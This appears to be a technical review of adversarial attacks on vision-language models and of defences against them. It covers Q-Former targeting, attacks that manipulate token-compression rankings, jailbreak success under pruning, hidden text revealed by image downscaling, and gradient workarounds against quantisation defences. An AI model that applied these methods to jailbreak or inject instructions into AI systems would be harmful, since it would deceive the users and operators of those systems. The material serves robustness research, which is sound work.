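| Model under attack | Connector | SU | MF-ii | Attack through the Q-Former |
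|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 37.4% | 69.3% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 36.8% | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 34.8% | 72.6% | 87.2% |
| LLaVA | Linear layer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Linear layer | 27.9% | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The three models with a Q-Former were the easiest to mislead with both the new attack and MF-ii. MF-ii doesn't use a Q-Former, so the difference can't come only from the choice of target. It may come from the encoder, because all three use EVA-CLIP and the two LLaVA models use CLIP. LLaVA was the easiest to mislead with SU, the weakest of these attacks on most of the models, so the ranking of the designs also depends on the attack.

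A variant of the attack changes one detail of the picture and leaves the rest alone. It finds the three query outputs that best match the false detail and keeps the other 29 close to their clean values. On InstructBLIP, the model gave the attacker's answer to the chosen question 85.8% of the time and still answered 86.0% of unrelated questions correctly. The best earlier method reached 76.8% and 70.1%. A user who checked the model with a few other questions would probably not notice the attack.

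The attacks transferred poorly to commercial models. The best success rate on this single-detail task was 16.6% on GPT-4 and 10.6% on Gemini 2.5.

### Why a compact summary is a convenient target

In InstructBLIP, all image information reaches the language model through the 32 vectors. An attacker who can change them affects the answer to every question, without running the language model while searching for an adversarial image. This saves most of the memory and makes the attack practical on modest hardware. All image information also passes through a wider connector's output, so an attacker could target that too, but it contains many more numbers and usually hasn't been trained to match captions.

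The Q-Former's training is probably the more important difference. Its first stage teaches it to match images with text, which gives an attacker a ready-made measure of how close an image is to a target sentence. The separate queries also let the attacker change some parts of the description and keep others unchanged. Developers often reuse a published Q-Former instead of training their own. MiniGPT-4 uses the Q-Former from BLIP-2, for example, so an attacker can practise on a component closely related to the one in the victim model.

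Attacks on video models fit this explanation. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) tested attacks built on image models against four video models. On average, attacks built on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 succeeded 54% to 58% of the time, and those built on LLaVA succeeded 48% of the time. Attacks built on BLIP-2 outperformed those built on LLaVA by 18 percentage points against Video-LLaMA, which also has a Q-Former, but by only 2 points against LLaVA-NeXT-Video. However, the attacks built on Q-Former models also used an extra objective that compared image features with text, so the connector wasn't the only difference.

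### What else differs between the models

There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the connector and then attacks both versions. The existing comparisons set whole models against each other. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA differ in at least four other ways:

- **Image encoder.** MiniGPT-4 uses a large EVA-CLIP encoder, and LLaVA a smaller CLIP encoder.
- **Language model.** Both started from Vicuna, but LLaVA's developers trained it further on conversations about images, while MiniGPT-4's left it unchanged.
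- **Safety training.** Further training on images can weaken a language model's refusals, and some of the other models in these comparisons started from language models with different safety training.
- **Resolution.** LLaVA-1.5 takes in images of 336 × 336 pixels, compared with 224 × 224 for most Q-Former models. This gives the model more detail and the attacker more pixels.

Changing the encoder alone can change the results a great deal. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) replaced the encoder in the LLaVA design with one trained on attacked images and captions at a very large scale. Under strong attacks, captions scored 28 CIDEr points higher on average than with earlier attack-resistant encoders, and accuracy on questions about images was 11.7% higher. These differences are larger than any that the connector could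 explain in the comparisons above.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that ignores the connector and computes gradients only through the image encoder. The connector then receives already corrupted features, and can help only if it happens to discard the corrupted part.

The language model may also matter. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) altered 200 images by up to 16/255 to make Qwen2.5-VL output "A coconut." The attack succeeded on 38 of them. On average, the connector's output moved towards the target for both the successful and the resistant images. For the resistant images, the representation moved back in the language model's later layers and ended further from the target than a clean image's. The researchers conclude that the language model decides the outcome.

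The paper's evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The average shift at the connector was over 50% larger for images on which the attack succeeded than for those that resisted it, so the outcome may have been partly decided by that stage. Another measurement in the paper gave exactly the same value for all 200 images, clean or attacked, which would be very unlikely if the calculation had used the images.

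Differences in training may also explain why some models are more robust than others. *Semantic Router* (2025) reports that Qwen and Intern models were less robust than LLaVA when users phrased their questions differently. It suggests that training the whole model together, as the developers of Qwen and Intern did, may let perturbations affect the language model more. But Qwen2.5-VL resisted more than LLaVA-1.5 in every jailbreak test that Zhao and colleagues ran, so a model's rank in one kind of attack doesn't predict its rank in another.

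### The closest thing to a test of width

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, came closer to a controlled comparison by varying the encoder, the resolution and the size of the language model in models that were otherwise alike. They list the connector among the design choices that might matter, but they didn't vary it.

Their test of resolution is still relevant to width, because a larger image produces more patches and therefore more visual tokens. With a CLIP encoder, going from 224 to 336 pixels raises the number of tokens from 256 to 576. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the model with more tokens did better on five of six tasks. With another encoder, SigLIP, going from 224 to 384 pixels helped on three tasks and hurt on three. So more than doubling the visual tokens didn't make the models consistently easier to attack.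 The larger images also contain more detail, which may have offset some harm from the wider channel.

They also combined two encoders in one model and attacked only the image that went to the first. The second encoder received a clean copy, yet the caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0 in one combination and from 125.9 to 25.2 in the other. The language model still received clean information, but the corrupted information largely overwhelmed the clean. This is another case of suppression. A narrower channel for the corrupted information might have helped only if the language model had learned to rely on the clean information.

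To test this properly, researchers would train several models on the same data, with the same encoder and language model, but with 8, 32, 128 and 576 queries in their Q-Formers. Adding a model that has a two-layer connector with 576 outputs would show whether any difference in resistance comes from the number of vectors or from the way the Q-Former computes them. Researchers would then have to attack each model with a method designed for it.

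The choice of target would also matter, because the short outputs in the existing tests use far less than the capacity of 32 vectors. A better test would measure the longest exact text an attacker can make the model output through each connector by changing only pixels. If the capacity limit has any practical effect, it should appear first in that measurement.

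## Does dropping or merging tokens remove the attack?

Dropping or merging tokens usually does not remove the attack. Token compression can discard most of an image's visual tokens, but many methods choose which ones to keep based on the image itself, so an attacker who controls the image can influence that choice. Researchers have repeatedly made models discard the part of an image that answers the question. There is much less evidence on whether compression blocks an attacker's instructions.

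### How a compressor chooses tokens

Developers often add token compression to a finished model to save computing time. *Position Is All You Need* (2026) sorts the methods into three groups. Similarity-based methods merge similar tokens, diversity-based methods keep tokens that differ as much as possible, and attention-based methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, set out the usual attention-based rule. It has three steps:

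1. Give each visual token j a score s_j, the average attention it receives from a set R of text tokens: s_j = (1/|R|) Σ_{i in R} a_ij
2. Rank all n visual tokens by score.
3. Keep the top ⌈r × n⌉ tokens, where r is the share to keep, and discard the rest.

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so at r = 0.2 it keeps 116. A smaller, invented example shows the weakness. A user asks whether the traffic light is red, the picture has six patches, and the compressor keeps two:

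| Patch | Score, original picture | Score, altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Car ahead | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Road | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Building | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hedge | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In the altered picture, the compressor keeps the hedge and the sky but drops the traffic light. The attacker didn't alter the traffic light itself, and a model without compression could still detect it.

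*Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026) describes the number of tokens as "an explicit interface constraint". This constraint limits how many vectors get through, but not what they contain. If a compressor keeps 32 of LLaVA's 576 patch vectors, their nominal capacity is 32 vectors × 1,024 dimensions × 16 bits = 524,288 bits, more than that of a typical query transformer.

Some compressors work inside the language model, after one or more layers have run. By then the text tokens have attended to every visual token, so they may hold information from tokens that the compressor drops. In that case, even the capacity of the surviving visual tokens isn't an upper limit on what the attacker can send.

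### Attacks on the ranking

Zhang and colleagues first tested random noise. They used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and kept between 10% and 100% of the tokens. Noise reduced accuracy more as the model kept fewer tokens. In one comparison, noise lowered LLaVA's accuracy by about 2 points without compression and about 9 points when the model kept a fifth of its tokens.

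Noise could lower accuracy by damaging the surviving tokens or by changing which ones survive. To separate these effects, the researchers gave the model a noisy picture but made the compressor use the token ranking from the clean one. Accuracy returned almost to its clean level, so most of the loss came from noise changing the ranking.

Their Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) targets the ranking directly. It alters only the least important regions of the picture, by up to 32/255, until their tokens outrank the most important ones. It also distorts the content of the promoted tokens, so that they are of little use to the model. The attacker has the model's weights and knows the compressor's settings. The results for LLaVA on POPE were:

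| Tokens kept | Clean picture | Attacked picture | Same attacked picture without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 60.5% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 94.0% | 56.2% | 91.0% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 47.6% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 36.3% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 15.9% | 96.5% |

The model can recover in later layers by attending to the right patches again, but not if compression has removed them. A developer who tests the model only without compression would miss the problem, which matters because some systems compress more heavily when they are busy.

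To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues define a compression sensitivity gap:

gap = (attacked accuracy / clean accuracy, without compression) − (attacked accuracy / clean accuracy, with compression)

For LLaVA at 20%, the gap is 94.1% − 41.1% = 53.0%. Across the paper's models, benchmarks and compressors, the average gap was 47.61% for CAA. The 2.36% reported for "baseline attacks" is the average for random noise only. Ordinary adversarial attacks, built for the uncompressed model, mostly had a negative gap. The accuracies listed for two compressors give a negative gap in 16 of 18 cases. Compression therefore gave slight protection against these attacks, although accuracy under them remained very low.

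A transfer version of the attack works without access to the target model or its compressor settings. It adds a border around the picture, optimised on another model to attract attention. The average gap was 29.97%. However, the border takes up about 30% of the patches and can contain any pixel values, so this attack is much easier to see. It also reduced the target models' accuracy without compression by 11% to 19%.

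Attempts to stop CAA did not work well. Detectors that compared a picture with blurred, rotated or JPEG-compressed copies couldn't tell attacked pictures from clean ones. Removing the regions that the model ranked highest reduced the gap from 57.6% to 16.2%, but with compression on, it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84.1% to 65.5%. Removing the regions that a second model ranked lowest left a gap of 47.1%, no better than removing regions at random.

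### Attacks that don't know the compressor

The stronger form of CAA requires detailed knowledge of the compressor, but three other attacks from 2026 require less. CAGE, from a different group, disrupts the tokens most likely to survive compression under a range of settings. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CIRA, which reverses the image encoder's ranking of tokens while trying to preserve the content of the ones it pushes down. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes FATA, which draws attention away from the 64 most important tokens and also preserves their content. For CIRA and FATA, the attacker needs the image encoder's weights but not the language model's weights or the question.

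Both groups tested their own attack on LLaVA-1.5 and reran CAA and CAGE for comparison:

| Attack | Li and colleagues: fails even without compression | Li and colleagues: fails only with compression | Yan and colleagues: accuracy retained without compression | Yan and colleagues: then fails with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 3.3% | 3.2% | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| CAGE | 50.2% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 43.1% |
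| CIRA | 6.9% | 20.4% | not tested | not tested |
| FATA | not tested | not tested | 96.3% | 22.1% |

The columns use different denominators. Yan and colleagues calculate their failure rate only over the attacked pictures that the uncompressed model still interprets correctly. CAGE leaves few such pictures because it damages the uncompressed model so badly. It is therefore a strong attack on the whole model but weaker evidence about compression itself.

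CAA looks far weaker in Yan and colleagues' results than in the original study by Zhang and colleagues. Yan and colleagues limited every attack to 2/255, a sixteenth of the original budget, which probably explains much of the difference.

Li and colleagues tested the same altered picture on four compressors at four token budgets. The share of compression-only failures rose from 12.0% when the model kept 192 tokens to 28.8% when it kept 32. Merging tokens isn't safer than dropping them, at least in the form PruMerge uses, which does both. PruMerge had the highest share of compression-only failures, at 32.0%, while the other three compressors averaged 15% to 18%. It also did worst on questions about text in pictures in Yan and colleagues' tests. With 192 tokens, FATA lowered PruMerge's accuracy from 84.5% to 60.4%, while the other compressors stayed at about 83%.

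The two studies disagree on how much the attack on the ranking contributes. When Li and colleagues removed that part of CIRA, compression-only failures on one compressor fell from 18.2% to 3.7%. When Yan and colleagues removed it from FATA, the failure rate fell only from 22.1% to 14.5%, even though the remaining small changes only tried to keep the picture's features intact. About two-thirds of FATA's failures may therefore come from answers that almost any small change would flip. Yan and colleagues measured failures at the smallest budget that preserved 80% of clean accuracy, where many answers may already have been close to changing.

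FATA's failure rate was higher on newer models, at 46.4% on Qwen3.5-9B and 40.4% on InternVL3.5-8B. These tests used adapted versions of the attack and much heavier compression, which left a ninth or an eighteenth of the tokens.

Li and colleagues also ran a test that held the number of tokens constant. They took altered pictures that the model got wrong only under compression and swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for dropped ones. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the failures, while swaps chosen with knowledge of the right answer corrected 42.0%. The altered pictures were also the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which tokens the compressor kept.

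This suggests making the ranking harder to manipulate as a defence. Li and colleagues ranked the tokens in four copies of the picture, three of them shifted by 7 pixels, and kept the tokens with the highest average rank. Compression-only failures fell from 18.2% to 3.4%, but rose back to 12.7% when the attacker could optimise against all four copies at once.

### Lost evidence and injected instructions

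All four attacks are designed to make the model answer wrongly, not to make it output chosen text or follow an instruction. They are cases of suppression, which the counting bound doesn't limit, so their success doesn't show that an attacker can send a long payload through a compressor.

Suppression can still lead to a harmful action. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driving system that answers "Yes" to an unsafe manoeuvre because compression discarded the critical part of the scene.

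The size of a payload depends on how much an attacker can write into the tokens that survive. The attacks on the ranking show that an attacker can often get chosen regions of a picture kept. Kuratov and colleagues stored over 1,500 tokens of text in one freely chosen vector, so even a few surviving tokens could in principle carry a long message. None of these four studies tested whether an attacker can find pixels that produce such vectors after compression.

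### What pruning does to jailbreaks

Jailbreak tests come closer to measuring whether a payload gets through, because the attacker wants a particular behaviour. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, tested LLaVA-1.5 on three sets of jailbreaks, using several pruning methods, which drop tokens. Many of the jailbreaks write the harmful request in the image or depict it. For comparison, the researchers also tested two separately trained models that summarise the image with learned queries, as a query transformer does.

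| Method | Visual tokens removed | Average jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0% | 54.0% |
| Random dropping | 75% | 52.7% |
| Six methods that keep "important" tokens | 75% | 59.8% to 63.2% |
| LLaVA-MQT (learned queries) | 99.3% | 46.8% |
| LLaVA-Mini (learned queries) | 99.8% | 32.0% |

Dropping tokens at random is the cleanest test of whether having fewer tokens weakens the attack, because the attacker can't influence which ones the model keeps. Removing three-quarters of the tokens made almost no difference to attack success. On one of the three benchmarks, it fell only from 59.4% to 55.6% with 80% of the tokens removed. It fell to 34.9% with 99% removed, but by then a model has lost most of its ability to understand pictures.

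Pruning tokens by importance made the jailbreaks more successful. This makes sense when the payload is readable text, because the user's question is about that text, so the compressor ranks it highly. Wang and colleagues add that dropping the background concentrates the model's attention on the harmful part. In a separate test, removing background regions raised the success rate from 59.4% to 65.9%, and removing foreground regions lowered it to 50.0%.

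LLaVA-Mini has the most encouraging results in the table, but they don't isolate the effect of width. LLaVA-Mini and LLaVA-MQT were trained differently from the other models, which could have changed how often they refuse.

Wang and colleagues' own defence, Safety-Aware Pruning, finds kept tokens that get a lot of attention and differ from a vector associated with safe answers. It then restores some randomly chosen dropped tokens and moves attention to them. With five pruning methods, average jailbreak success fell to between 44.8% and 50.2%, which is lower than without any pruning. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most about 2%. The largest reduction they report, from 72.0% to 10.3% on one benchmark, required applying the same treatment to the text tokens. Treating the image alone lowered the rate only to 54.6%.

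They did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one would take a lot of resources because the attacker would have to allow for more than a hundred pruning methods. The CIRA results weaken this argument, since one altered picture worked against four compressors the attacker knew nothing about.

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive attack in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*. Their method discards the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the later half of the text, on the theory that these tokens are unlike anything the language model learned from text. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL's average refusal rate on three jailbreak benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 33.7%.

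This rule is close to the importance-based pruning that made LLaVA-1.5 easier to jailbreak. Much of the difference seems to come from the stage at which pruning happens. FastV, a standard method that prunes early in the language model, reduced Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on one benchmark from 19% to zero. When Gu and colleagues moved FastV to the middle layers, refusals rose to 29.5%. The best layer varied, and they chose it separately for each benchmark. With a single fixed layer, the refusal rate still rose from 19% to 30.5% on the first benchmark, but only from 33.7% to 35.6% on another.

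For the adaptive test, the attacker knew the pruning rule and optimised the picture through it, to make the model begin its answer with a compliant phrase:

| Pixel budget | No pruning | Pruning, attacker unaware | Pruning, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 58% | 4% | 12% |
| 32/255 | 62% | 8% | 18% |
| 64/255 | 66% | 10% | 18% |
| No limit | 66% | 14% | 32% |

Pruning at least halved the success rate, even against the adaptive attacker. This is the strongest evidence for token compression as a defence, but it comes from one attack method with one target phrase, and a better search could succeed more often. The defence must work by changing how the model responds to the payload or by making a successful attack image harder to find. It can't work by limiting how much information the model receives from the image, because pruning in the middle layers happens after the text tokens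 have absorbed information from the whole image.

Pruning also helped against jailbreaks that weren't designed with it in mind. FORCE, an attack built to transfer between models, succeeded 11% and 2.7% of the time on two sets of harmful requests without pruning, and never with it. On jailbreak pictures altered with CAGE, pruning raised refusals from 16.4% to 29.8%. But it restored almost none of the accuracy that CAGE takes away on ordinary questions, which was 39.2% without pruning and 39.7% with it, compared with about 60% on clean pictures. Pruning also lowered the model's score on a test of reading text in images from 861 to 753 out of 1,000. On one benchmark, refusals rose from 19% to 31.5% with pruning alone, to 72% with AdaShield, a defensive prompt that removes no tokens, and to 93.8% with both.

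A compressor can average neighbouring tokens regardless of their content instead of ranking them, which leaves the attacker no selection to manipulate. But when Gu and colleagues tested this method, average pooling, on Qwen2.5-VL, the refusal rate was 19.8%, slightly lower than with no compression. On LLaVA-OneVision, it rose from 15.5% to 21.3%.

### Shrinking the image

Many systems downscale large pictures before passing them to the image encoder. This narrows the channel with a fixed rule, but an attacker who knows the rule can design a picture to exploit it. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits described pictures in which hidden text appears only after downscaling.

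For example, suppose software shrinks a picture from 2,048 × 2,048 pixels to 512 × 512 in the simplest way, by keeping one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. The attacker writes a message in the pixels the software keeps and fills the other 15 in each block with an ordinary scene. A person looking at the original sees mostly the scene, while the model receives only the message. Common methods blend several pixels instead of picking one, so the attacker has to solve for pixel values that blend into the message.

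Reducing the picture cuts its nominal capacity by a factor of 16, to about 6.3 million bits, which is still far more than a written instruction needs. Here the reduction also reveals the payload, so a person who checks the original picture will miss it. Any check has to use the reduced version that the model receives.

### Compressing text

Developers also compress long prompts before a language model reads them. *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) describes two well-known tools. LLMLingua uses a small language model to estimate how important each token is, and LLMLingua-2 trains a classifier to decide which tokens to keep. Both tools base their decisions on the text, so someone who writes the text can try to influence which tokens are kept.

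Compression might weaken some jailbreaks by breaking up the exact sequence of tokens they depend on. But general-purpose compressors remove predictable words first, so they may well keep the nonsense suffixes found by gradient search, which are hard to predict. *SecurityLingua* (2025) proposes a compressor designed for security, which strips the noise from a jailbreak prompt to expose the underlying request. This could help a model recognise that the request is harmful. It helps less against prompt injection, where the instruction may be a short, plain sentence with no noise to remove.

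An attacker could also exploit what the compressor deletes. If a document says "do not approve this invoice" and the compressor drops "not" as a minor word, the meaning reverses. *Out of Sight* (2026), which proposes a compression-aware way to protect web content from AI crawlers, cites a paper called *CompressionAttack* that treats prompt compression as a new way to attack agents.

A compressor that only deletes words can't add any that the attacker didn't write, but that is a weak limit. A 1,000-token page cut to 200 tokens can still carry about 3,120 bits at 15.6 bits per token, ten times as many as a 20-token jailbreak suffix.

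## Does quantisation stop attacks?

Quantisation stops many attacks that don't take it into account, but it has mostly failed against attackers who do. Quantising a value means replacing it with the nearest one on a limited list, which sets a firm limit on how much information a channel can carry. It also blocks the gradients that attackers normally follow. Much of the robustness that developers have credited to quantisation seems to come from this blocking, which researchers learned to get around years ago.

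### Rounding pixels, patterns and vectors

The simplest kind of quantisation is bit-depth reduction, which rounds each colour value in an image. Keeping 8 levels instead of 256 cuts each value from 8 bits to 3, so a 224 × 224 image can carry at most 451,584 bits, down from about 1.2 million.

Suppose an attacker can move each value by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The 8 levels are 32 steps apart, so a change survives only if the value starts within 8 steps of one of the 7 boundaries between levels. 112 of the 256 possible values do, or about 44%. If the picture's values are evenly spread, rounding erases every change to the other 56%, and the attacker can choose between two levels for the rest. This leaves the attacker about 66,000 bits, compared with 615,000 without rounding. But the surviving changes get bigger, because a value that crosses a boundary moves by 32 steps.

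JPEG compression cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern rather than the pixel values. It rounds fine patterns most heavily because people hardly notice them, and a quality setting controls how heavy the rounding is.

Vector quantisation applies the same idea to the vectors inside a model. Given a codebook of vectors e₁, e₂, …, e_K and an encoder output h, the quantiser finds

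k = arg min_i ‖h − e_i‖²

The quantiser finds k, the number of the codebook entry closest to h, and passes on that entry, e_k, in place of h. For example, if the codebook contains only (0, 0) and (4, 0), the vector (1.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0). The output is still (0, 0) if the vector moves to (1.9, 0.5), but it changes to (4, 0) if the vector moves to (2.1, 0.5).

A codebook doesn't necessarily remove small changes to pixels, because the encoder can turn them into large changes in its output h. This is how even the failed attacks by Bhagwatkar and colleagues could change most of TiTok's 128 tokens.

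### Rounding a model's weights

Quantisation can also mean storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values. The copy still receives every token and pixel that the original would, so this doesn't narrow the input. The rounding changes how the model responds, and its effect on safety is hard to predict.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 11 copies made with two common 4-bit methods. Seven refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often than the originals, although their measured output quality was about the same or better. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found shifts in both directions. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, while a copy of Qwen2.5-3B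 became more likely to continue a harmful answer when given its first words. An attacker can also publish a model that behaves well until someone quantises it. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a remedy for this type of backdoor.

### Erased changes and blocked gradients

Quantising the input can protect a model by erasing the attacker's changes, so that the model receives exactly what it would have received from the clean picture. This works against any attacker whose changes are too small to move a value across a boundary between quantisation levels.

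Quantisation can also protect a model by making attacks harder to find. Gradient attacks use the gradient to decide how to change the input. With rounding, a tiny change to the input leaves the output the same at almost every point, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. A working attack may still fit through the channel, but this kind of search can't find it.

Developers face the same problem when they train a model that contains a codebook, because training also relies on gradients. They often solve it with the straight-through estimator, and attackers can use it too. At each step of the search, the attacker runs the real system, including the rounding, to see how close the output is to the goal. To decide where to move next, the attacker calculates the gradient as if the rounding had left its input unchanged. If g is the rounding step and f is the rest of the model,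 then

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

The approximation is useful because the quantised input g(x) is close to x. Although g is flat within each quantisation level, its output still rises with x overall, and the estimator recovers that overall slope. If a transformation changes its input more drastically, the attacker can calculate the gradient through a smooth function that roughly imitates it.

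Anyone who can train a codebook model end to end already has a usable gradient through the codebook, so blocked gradients are unlikely to protect such a model for long.

### How blocked gradients misled researchers

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers had argued that these defences would resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other one partly.

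Two of the broken defences used quantisation. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten places, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers knew that ordinary gradients wouldn't work on such input, so they built an attack specifically for it. Under that attack, a model still had 50% accuracy on small photographs at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used gradients from a smooth version of the encoding to reduce accuracy to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget.

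The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. Adding the encoding made the defence worse because the model had trained against a weak attack and wasn't prepared for a stronger one.

The other defence transformed pictures before classifying them. Its designers tested five transformations, including bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and the strongest kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG with the straight-through estimator, and the other three with related methods. They cut accuracy under the strongest transformation to 0% at the smallest budget the designers had considered, and could choose the wrong label every time.

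Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence is only blocking gradients:

- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
- An attacker without access to the weights does better than one who has them.
- An attack with no limit on pixel changes sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds working inputs where gradient search finds none.
- A larger pixel budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

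Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign. Attack images made on a different model lowered the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, which used the model's weights, lowered it only to 80%.

A defence can also block gradients without showing any of these signs. Researchers began to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it doesn't cover every case.

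### Q-MLLM

Q-MLLM (Zhao et al., NDSS 2026) applies the nearest-entry rule with two codebooks. A 16,000-entry codebook supplies the patch vectors that the language model receives. A 128-entry codebook is used to classify the whole picture, and the model stops if the nearest entry is marked as toxic.

To mark the toxic entries, Zhao and colleagues ran the model on 50 pictures from each of several toxic categories, such as weapons and gore, and on 500 neutral pictures. They counted an entry as toxic if more than 60% of the pictures assigned to it came from one toxic category.

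Zhao and colleagues tested the model on the four jailbreak attacks they had used on undefended models, and ran one of them, ImgJP, at three pixel budgets. The table gives the share of attempts that each defence resisted. CAT trains a model on attacks, and ETA checks both the picture and the answer for harmful content. The last column shows InstructBLIP, a model with a query transformer, after they added the two codebooks.

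| Attack | CAT | ETA | Q-MLLM | InstructBLIP with codebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, up to 8/255 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ImgJP, no limit | 83.1% | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| VAA, no limit | 95.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| FigStep (request written in the picture) | 88.6% | 92.2% | 96.6% | 90.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench (request illustrated) | 58.2% | 84.1% | 96.5% | 87.8% |
| Average of all six tests | 84.7% | 92.1% | 98.4% | 95.9% |

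Q-MLLM's only failure on VAA was a request it also answered without a picture, so the optimised images gave the attacker no advantage in these tests. Visible payloads helped the attacker slightly. Q-MLLM answered none of the requests from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench without pictures, but about 3.5% of them with pictures.

The codebooks lowered accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about objects in pictures. Q-MLLM scored 78.2, 79.9 and 78.5 on its three parts, compared with 84.1, 83.6 and 82.3 for LLaVA-1.5, the model it is based on. Q-MLLM did better on science questions with pictures, scoring 66.2% compared with 61.2%. Training it on a larger dataset raised its POPE scores to 85.9, 83.5 and 82.4, but LLaVA-1.5 didn't get the extra training, so this doesn't show that codebooks can be added without losing accuracy.

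### Why Q-MLLM's results may not last

Zhao and colleagues attribute Q-MLLM's resistance to optimised images mainly to blocked gradients. They call the codebook a "non-differentiable barrier", and support this by tracking the attacker's loss on one harmful request. The loss falls as the model gets closer to giving the answer the attacker wants. It fell steadily against LLaVA-1.5, but against Q-MLLM it stopped falling after about 250 steps. With steps half as large, it barely moved, because the changes were too small to reach another codebook entry. With steps four times as large, it kept changing for about 500 steps before levelling off.

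These curves show that this search got stuck, but they don't rule out a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues saw similar failures in defences that later fell to 0% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues approximated gradients through the codebooks when they trained Q-MLLM, so an attacker with the weights could do the same.

The attack in these tests may already have used such an approximation, since the loss wouldn't have fallen for 250 steps if no useful gradient had reached the pixels. If so, Q-MLLM's results are stronger evidence than the explanation of them suggests. But Zhao and colleagues don't report an attack designed around the codebook, such as one that tries several smooth substitutes or restarts when it gets stuck.

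ImgJP failed completely with no pixel limit, which resembles the third warning sign. For a classifier, this would be clear evidence of a poor attack, since an attacker with no limit can submit a picture of something else. For a jailbreak, the evidence is weaker, because there may be no picture that makes a particular model comply.

Gradient-free attacks try random changes and keep those that help. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test these attacks and can't guarantee that Q-MLLM would resist them. They expect such attacks to be difficult because the attacker has only 16,000 patch entries to choose from. However, the attacker can choose an entry for each of 576 patches, and Nurlanov and colleagues' gradient-free attack on Llama 2 worked well with only 20 tokens.

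There seems to be no published adaptive attack on Q-MLLM, so its 98.4% measures how well it does against attacks designed for models without a codebook.

### Jailbreaking Chameleon through a substitute

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) ran an attack of this kind on Chameleon, Meta's model that turns each picture into 1,024 codebook tokens. They trained small networks to imitate the tokeniser's rounding step with a smooth function. With one of these networks in place of the rounding step, they optimised a picture for each of 80 harmful requests and set no limit on pixel changes.

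They compared two substitutes. One turned each encoder output directly into a vector for the language model. The other produced a weighted mixture of the tokens in the vocabulary. After optimising the pictures, they tested them both with the substitute still in place and with the real tokeniser:

| Substitute used to make the picture | Success with the substitute in place | Success through the real tokeniser |
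|---|---|---|
| Direct vectors | 70.0% | 0% |
| Mixture of tokens | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Only the last column describes Chameleon as people would use it. The attack raised the success rate from 2.5% to 47.5%, which is a serious failure for a model whose image channel is entirely discrete.

The 0% result shows that a codebook can remove a payload. The direct substitute let the attacker use vectors between codebook entries or far from them, and the real tokeniser rounded those to ordinary entries. The mixture kept the search closer to real tokens, so more of its pictures still worked after rounding.

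Neither figure is an upper limit on what an attacker can do. Rando and colleagues used the substitute both to run the model and to calculate gradients. Athalye and colleagues had found that this can be many times less effective than running the real system and using the substitute only for gradients. An attack that used the substitute only for gradients might exceed 47.5%.

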